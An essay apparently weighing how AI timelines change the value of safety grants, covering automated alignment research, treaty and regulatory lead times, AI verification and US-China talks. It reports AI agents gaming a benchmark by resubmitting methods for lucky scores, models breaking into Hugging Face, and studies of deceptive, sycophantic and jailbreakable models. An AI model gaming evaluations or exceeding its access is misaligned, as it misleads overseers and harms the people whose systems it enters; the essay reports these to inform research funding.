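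Even at that discount, Nesov's handover argument gives donors who expect fast progress a reason to fund some theory. Suppose a theory grant is worth 1 in a slow world and 0.1 in a fast one. A donor who thinks a fast world is 80% likely should value the grant at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is 40% more than if unfinished work were worthless. For a donor who thinks it is 20% likely, the handover adds only 2.5%.

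### What automated researchers did in 2026

The handover needs AI that can do alignment research, and there is now some evidence on whether AI can do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

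Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and was scored on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and hid one benchmark for each fault from them.

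The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

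Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic's most striking figure, that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, compares the agents with the average human proposal. The agents were only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

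Benchmark scores only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and the study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

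Anthropic's previous study had a similar pattern. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher, while two of the researchers recovered 23% after a week of tuning existing methods. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

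Most of this evidence is about parallel work, where an attempt takes half an hour, many can run at once, and a score shows which one worked. But the August study also provides some evidence about short chains, because its agents built on earlier results. Five agents shared 150 attempts, so each made about thirty in a row within two days. AI can evidently get through a sequence quickly when every step is short and easy to grade.

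Another test in the August study comes closer to the chain of model generations. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered one step in the chain, between two models of similar ability, and ten faults that people already knew how to measure.

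Theoretical work has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment depends on many tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad, such as judging what a set of test results implies about a much more capable system. Training AI on human approval in those tasks would teach it to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They expect the resulting safety case could look convincing and be badly wrong even if the AI didn't intend to deceive anyone. No experiment on long-horizon research supports this argument, but it applies fully to an unfinished theory, because the people who hand one over to AI would need to recognise a correct completion.

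Some steps also involve waiting. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. An AI that thinks faster than people can shorten the thinking in a step, but it can't shorten a long run by the same factor. Suppose each two-year step in the five-step programme consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of experiments. If AI did the thinking ten times faster and the experiments took as long as before, each step would take about eight months, and the whole programme would take three and a quarter years instead of ten.

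That would fit into a five-year fast world, but only if such an AI were available within the first 21 months. It would also have to be good at safety research before AI greatly speeds up capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a favourable scenario in which AI helps solve the main safety problems in 2030 and accelerates capabilities only in 2032. If capabilities research speeds up first, AI could finish the theory quickly and still be too late.

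## How long treaties take, and what that shows

AI might shorten a research programme, but a treaty also needs governments to want it, and that can take decades. The time past treaties took is some evidence that money for AI treaties is worth much more if AI progress is slow, though it is weaker evidence than it first seems.

A treaty's lead time runs from the first serious proposal until the treaty works in practice. After the proposal, governments open formal talks and agree on a text that states can sign. Enough states then have to ratify it, usually by a vote in parliament, before it enters into force. The last step is verification, which means checking that members comply.

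### Eight agreements

The table covers eight agreements on dangerous technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would prohibit those too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Vienna Convention commits its members to protect the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol later added limits.

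| Agreement | First serious proposal | Formal talks begin | Opens for signature | Enters into force | Verification begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Dec 1953 | Jan 1954 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 1962 |
| Partial Test Ban | Apr 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | At once, with each side's own detectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | Never |
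| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1972 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Apr 1954 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not in force | 2000, provisionally |
| Vienna Convention | May 1981 | Jan 1982 | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | No limits to check |
| Montreal Protocol | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1989, from members' own reports |

The next table turns these dates into years.

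| Agreement | Proposal to talks | Talks to signature | Signature to force | Proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Partial Test Ban | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 8.0 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 25.1 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 39.8 | 2.7 | over 30 | over 72 |
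| Vienna Convention | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Montreal Protocol | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Median | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 8.4 |

Of the eight agreements, only the one that created the IAEA came into force within five years of being proposed, and five did so within ten. If AI treaties followed the same pattern, one proposed today would have a one-in-eight chance of being in force in five years and a five-in-eight chance in ten. This is the best statistical evidence in the record that safety money is worth more if AI progress is slow, but it comes from only eight famous treaties.

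The negotiations were fairly short, with seven of the eight taking less than five years. The waits before them varied much more, from about a month to almost forty years, and account for most of the difference between quick treaties and slow ones.

The dates in the first two columns involve some judgement. Diplomats discussed chemical weapons throughout the 1970s, before they set up a working group to negotiate a ban. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused. Counting from that proposal, the IAEA's lead time is 11 years.

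A treaty can also enter into force long before it works. IAEA inspectors made their first visit about five years after the agency's statute took effect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### What filled the years: the nuclear test ban

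In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. For about four years the Western powers refused to treat a test ban separately from wider disarmament, so there was very little progress toward one.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. They concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with inspections of suspicious events, could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Talks on a ban opened that October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing.

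The estimate soon proved too optimistic. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the scientists had expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like bombs. Physicists at the RAND Corporation then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. The American government responded with Project Vela, a research programme that paid for detection satellites and more than a hundred standard seismic stations around the world. Seismology improved enormously as a result, but this took years, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened in the meantime. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960 and resumed testing in September 1961.

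By the winter after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and later seven. In ten days of final talks in July 1963, they gave up on banning underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections, and agreed to ban the others, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

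This compromise left a large gap, and most nuclear tests in history took place underground after the treaty. From 1976, an international group of experts at the Geneva disarmament conference designed a worldwide system for sharing seismic data, and ran large trials of it in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments opened talks on a comprehensive ban in 1994, the experts had a design ready, and the talks took under three years.

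The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. In 2006, when many of its stations had yet to open, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

So the science took decades, but it was ready before governments were ready to agree. It is hard to say how much the scientific doubts delayed a ban in the 1960s. Opponents had strong reasons to stress them, and a gap of four inspections a year looks more like a political disagreement than a technical one.

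### How much preparation an AI treaty needs

The equivalent problem for AI is checking what a rival's data centres are doing without learning its secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the start of this research to a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the field is about six years old. The most detailed estimates of preparation time are in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

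| Method | Preparation needed | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Learn what permitted work looks like from a chip's power use and data traffic, then watch for anything else | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Add a tamper-proof monitoring processor to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
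| Build new chips with stronger security and replace the old ones | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Build chips that can run AI models but cannot train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |

Scher and Thiergart add that some of the work has to start early because it involves long steps that can't be done in parallel. One example is building a data centre that both sides trust to re-run samples of each other's work. Neither side can easily rule out a backdoor added to the hardware somewhere in the supply chain, and solving this might take years of collaboration.

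Two later reports broadly agree with these estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three rely on chip features or attached devices, and without much more research, a determined state could probably get around them. The paper gives no dates.

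*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Rules on data-centre computations become verifiable only after the five years. A joint system to detect AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe", while rules on AI weapons stay hard to verify. Harack and colleagues chose five years as a point of comparison, and they say elsewhere that a few years of intense work might be enough for data centres.

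These estimates are shorter than the 8.4-year median for the eight treaties, and engineers can do the work before or during the talks. But they come from researchers who want governments to take verification seriously, and nobody has tested the methods between hostile states. They also assume that someone is paying for the work, and extra time won't bring the methods closer if nobody starts it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of secure model testing to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. Sixteen months later, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated both the forecast and the warning.

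*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, because the IAEA has done similar work for decades. But inspectors are expensive and can't watch continuously. The strictest level of auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destroying sample chips to examine them, is not yet feasible. States have used crude verification methods before. In the 1990s the United States chopped up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the desert, where Russian satellites could photograph them. Ord has suggested that states could destroy AI chips in a similar way.

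More time may also make verification harder, because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips and to spread training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of limiting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't join a large training run. They warn that new training methods could make any particular limit useless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes an agreement to delay superintelligence, and argues that controlling chips isn't enough because better algorithms and data would still push AI forward. The agreement would therefore monitor some kinds of research and ban others, with inspectors checking compliance. Such measures are probably much more necessary for a ban that must last fifteen years than for one that must last two.

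MIRI also sees an advantage in delay. AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, and an international agreement that slowed progress might let evaluators catch up. This only helps if governments can first reach an agreement with the weaker tools they have now.

### Washington and Beijing since May 2026

A useful agreement on advanced AI would probably have to include the United States and China. They held a round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the dialogue did not continue under President Trump. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for that autumn, more than two years after Geneva, as the first under the Trump administration.

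The US and China then moved fairly quickly. They held a first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the Chinese government, except that it says "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both governments planned another exchange in or by November.

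Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks there would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

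The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It is also unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting or part of the summit. In the terms of the tables above, the two countries are talking about AI but have not begun to negotiate a treaty.

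Even the incident channel needs groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and assign technical staff to the job. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

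Those relations are also unstable. Three days before the summit, the American government restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain the truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

### What long lead times prove

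The table suggests that an AI treaty proposed today is five times as likely to be in force in ten years as in five. That ratio is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look, for several reasons.

The sample contains only agreements that reached a final text, so it leaves out the 1946 nuclear plan, the biological weapons protocol, and a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs that President Clinton proposed in 1993 and governments have never properly negotiated. If there were one such failure for every treaty in the table, the chance of success would be one in sixteen within five years and five in sixteen within ten. Success would still be five times as likely within ten years as within five, but the gain from the extra five years would fall from 50 percentage points to 25.

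Crises can also make governments act quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took five months to agree on a convention requiring countries to report such accidents, and it came into force a month later. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to act against the financing of terrorism. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to Cuba and 9/11 as evidence that a severe AI scare could produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

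Fast treaties tend to be simpler than slow ones. The hotline and the Chernobyl convention committed states to communicate, and neither limited what a state could build. The IAEA had also published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before Chernobyl. They attracted little attention at first, but after the accident they saved the convention's drafters months. Work on an AI incident channel or an inspection manual could help in the same way, and it would be most useful if AI progress is fast, because governments would have no time to start from nothing.

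Some of the typical lead time is unavoidable, since engineers need time to build monitoring equipment and parliaments need time to vote. But the long waits before talks began mostly reflect governments that didn't want a treaty yet. More years would help an AI treaty only if governments became more willing over that time. They might if AI became visibly dangerous step by step, but they might also become less willing. James Fearon, a political scientist, argued in 1998 that a long future gives states a reason to bargain harder, because each will have to live with the terms for many years. A state that expects AI to stay manageable for decades can hold out for a better deal.

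Leaders also change, which can help or harm a treaty. American and Soviet negotiators spent years on a treaty to eliminate medium-range nuclear missiles, and the Soviet side walked out in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the two countries signed in 1987, with inspections that earlier Soviet leaders would probably have refused. Harack and colleagues give some of the credit to new ways of verifying missiles. But the United States left that treaty in 2019, as it had left a treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban in 2023. So if AI progress is slow, a treaty signed early must also last until transformative AI arrives, and some of the most important arms treaties lasted only about thirty years.

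A treaty to slow AI down that takes eight years to negotiate is too late if AI would otherwise arrive in four. If AI would take thirty years anyway, the treaty would be ready in time but less useful. A donor who wants to create a slow world through a treaty therefore needs one that can be negotiated quickly, and can't justify the grant by pointing to the time a slow world would allow.

Even if all these doubts turned out to be minor, the lead time wouldn't tell a donor what a dollar is worth. That depends on what the dollar changes. Suppose an agreement on how to handle very powerful AI will be ready in eight years, and a grant would make it ready in seven. The grant matters only if AI arrives during the eighth year. If AI arrives in year three, the agreement is too late with or without the grant, and if it arrives in year twenty, the agreement is in time either way. The gain is

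q × f × B

where q is the chance that the agreement succeeds at all, f is the chance that AI arrives in the year gained, and B is the benefit of having the agreement in place when AI arrives. Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and his median of 2038 leave about 30% for the seven years in between, or about 4% a year. If the agreement has a 30% chance of success, speeding it up by a year is worth a little over 1% of B.

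A grant can also raise q, the chance that an agreement happens at all. Ord's forecast gives about a two-in-three chance that AI takes more than eight years to arrive, so raising q by one percentage point is worth about 0.7% of B, which is less than the gain from the one-year speed-up. The earlier donor who gives a fast world a four-in-five chance would get at most 0.2% of B from the same increase, because the agreement would usually come too late. This is the part of the argument for slow worlds that still holds. It is strongest for grants that make a slow treaty more likely, and weaker for grants that shorten the process or prepare for a crisis.

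### What private money bought

Donors have paid for arms control work since the 1950s, and some of it had an effect long before any treaty did. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, a Canadian village. The meetings became a regular series. At a 1962 meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested that sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory could replace some inspections. Khrushchev offered to accept three of them that December, within months of the meeting, but the idea wasn't enough to save the comprehensive test ban.

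The clearest case is from 1986, when the Reagan administration was refusing to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify one. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists had equipment running there by July, about two months later. Private donors paid for the project, which cost very little compared with Project Vela. It showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its soil, and in 1988 the two governments ran a joint verification experiment at each other's test sites. They might have done so without the charity, since Gorbachev was already making the Soviet Union more open.

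Another grant worked even faster. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded a Harvard study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in November. In December Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons.

In all three cases the money produced results within weeks or a few years, much faster than the treaties in the table. The donors paid for people to work on something governments were neglecting, and the work was ready when a politician wanted it, so they did not have to fund the whole lead time of a treaty. Treaty dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a grant needs. A donor who expects AI by 2031 could fund a prototype monitoring device or a draft incident protocol and have it finished in time, even if a full treaty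 would take until 2040.

These successes are also a selected sample. In 2006 money from the MacArthur Foundation helped launch an expert panel on the material used in nuclear bombs. The panel published a draft treaty to ban production of the material, with a plan for verification, but governments have still not started to negotiate one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities formed in 1992, got a treaty within five years, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be worth little.

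Baker and colleagues list philanthropists among the possible funders of AI verification research, along with government AI safety institutes and DARPA, the American military's research agency. Governments have far more money, and Project Vela shows how thoroughly they can take over a technical problem once they care about it. By then, another private dollar for seismology would have done very little. The charity's project in Kazakhstan was valuable because the American government wasn't willing to do it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* for building tools now that would let states and companies prove they are following rules without exposing their secrets. If neither Washington nor Beijing is paying for much of this, a donor could do a lot of good by funding this work today, whether AI arrives in five years or fifteen.

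## How long laws and regulators take

A government can pass a law without waiting for its rivals, so laws on AI should come sooner than treaties. But a law does little until a regulator can enforce it. Officials first have to draft a proposal and get it through a legislature. Technical committees then write standards that spell out how a company can show it complies. The regulator has to hire people who understand the technology, ask companies for evidence, inspect them, and punish those that break the rules.

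### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI so far. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or running medical devices. It also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on its text. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

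| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 Apr 2021 | – | – |
| Council agrees its position | 6 Dec 2022 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 Dec 2023 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Council's final vote | 21 May 2024 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Act enters into force | 1 Aug 2024 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| First bans apply | 2 Feb 2025 | 6 | 3.8 |
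| General-purpose model rules apply | 2 Aug 2025 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Commission can enforce those rules | 2 Aug 2026 | 12 | 5.3 |
| Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 Dec 2027 | 16 | 6.6 |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI inside products | 2 Aug 2028 | 8 | 7.3 |

More than half of the seven years fall after the Act entered into force. The rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

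The rules for general-purpose models matter most for catastrophic risk, and they took less time than the table suggests. The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI by what people use it for and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Parliament added duties for the models behind such products in June 2023. Enforcement began about three years later. Lawmakers could add the duties quickly because they already had a bill to put them in.

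### Staff, first questions and a postponement

The Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD, half a year before the Act entered into force. Hiring still fell behind. Job adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and some applicants took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The unit that supervises the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*).

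Just before the enforcement powers began, that unit had 36 people by one count (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and over 40 by the Commission's (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Adding the unit that handles compliance brings the total to 71, and about 40 more posts are expected in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Pour Demain, a nonprofit, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). At 40 new people a year, the two units would reach 160 in early 2029.

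The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

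The Office was also reacting to events. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. Campaigners wanted it to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

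Fines may be some way off. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened its first formal case that December, and it issued its first fine, against X, in December 2025. If the AI Act follows the same timeline, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come in late 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

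The high-risk rules went worse. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce them, but by June 2026 only nine of 27 had fully done so, according to Forkast. Governments could not approve the independent firms that check high-risk products until those authorities existed, the head of the firms' trade body told Euronews (2025). The technical standards were also late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing both delays. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start.

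### Faster routes

Other governments have moved much faster, partly by attempting less.

| Route | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Apr 2023: government announces £100 million | Nov 2023: institute launches | 0.5 |
| Illinois audit law | May 2026: House vote | Jan 2028: audit duty begins | 1.6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mar 2025: bill introduced | Jan 2027: takes effect | 1.8 |
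| California's SB 53 | Feb 2024: forerunner introduced | Jan 2026: most duties apply | 1.9 |
| EU general-purpose rules | Apr 2021: Act proposed | Aug 2026: enforcement begins | 5.3 |

The British institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, needed no new law. It published its first test results in May 2024, about a year after the government announced the money. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, roughly 90 of them technical. According to Transformer, the government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, let it pay above civil service rates and allowed it to hire people of nearly any nationality. But it can't demand access to a model or fine anyone, so it depends on companies' cooperation, which could end when test results become expensive for them.

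California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, the original version would have required developers to determine that their most powerful models lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing them. Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report shaped SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini (2025) calls "pared-back". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks.

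Later states could copy this work. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Dougherty (2026) reports that the Illinois law builds on both earlier ones. The Illinois House passed it unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Illinois is the first state to make developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The row for Illinois leaves out the time before the House vote, which makes the state look quicker than it was.

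The state laws are fast mainly because nobody has to write a technical standard first, the step that held up Europe's high-risk rules. Each company writes its own safety plan instead. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep to their own commitments. A weak plan could therefore pass. Auditors also need skills that few people have. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for large technology companies, has argued that no credible audit industry exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. CCIA's members would rather not be audited, but its point is plausible, and the 18 months between the signing and the first audits leave little time to build an audit industry.

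### How American drug regulation became competent

A regulator can take decades to become good at its job. America's 1906 drug law let federal officials prosecute people who sold adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but gave them no power to check a drug before it went on sale. Congress received a bill to replace the law in 1933 but still had not passed it in 1937, when a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

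In 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had been at the agency for about a month, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety evidence until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. She was already an experienced pharmacologist and doctor, and had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings as a graduate student. In 1962 Congress also made companies prove that their drugs work, and the FDA spent years reviewing the thousands of drugs it had approved since 1938 without that proof.

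The FDA took 32 years to get the power to check drugs' safety in advance, and another 24 to get the power to check whether they worked. Disasters prompted both laws. An AI regulator can go faster, since it can copy older agencies and hire people who already test models. But the thalidomide case shows why trained staff matter more than when a regulator's powers begin. With a less sceptical reviewer, the FDA would probably have approved the drug under the same law.

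### What the extra years buy and cost

Extra years are useful if people spend them learning. California's veto led to an expert report and a law that other states were willing to copy, although that law is weaker than the bill Newsom rejected. European lawmakers also learned from the parts of the Act already in force. Their postponement law took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the Act itself. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Council proposed the ban in March 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. If amending a law is this much faster than passing one, even people who expect slow AI progress should prefer passing an imperfect law early to waiting for a good one.

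The drawbacks also grow with time. New technology can make a draft law outdated, as ChatGPT did with the European Commission's draft AI Act. Current laws may have the same problem as treaty limits on chips, because the EU and California both use the amount of computing power used in training to help decide which models to cover.

Companies also get longer to lobby. In November 2023, a month before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy argued for letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. French and German AI start-ups had pressed for lighter rules, but the binding rules survived. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that CCIA's European branch asked for the high-risk duties to be postponed to fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The final law has exactly those dates, but the Commission had already proposed them as the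 latest possible dates, so the match may not be due to lobbying. European telecoms companies asked to wait until a year after the standards were ready, but the law didn't give them that. Missing standards and authorities are enough to explain the delay, though lobbying may have made it easier to accept.

Like a treaty, a law can lose its force. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Suppose a law takes five years to start working and then, if nobody keeps defending it, has a 5% chance each year of losing its force. The law would be intact if AI arrived in year five, but the chance that it was still working would be 77% in year ten and 46% in year twenty.

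### Where donors come in

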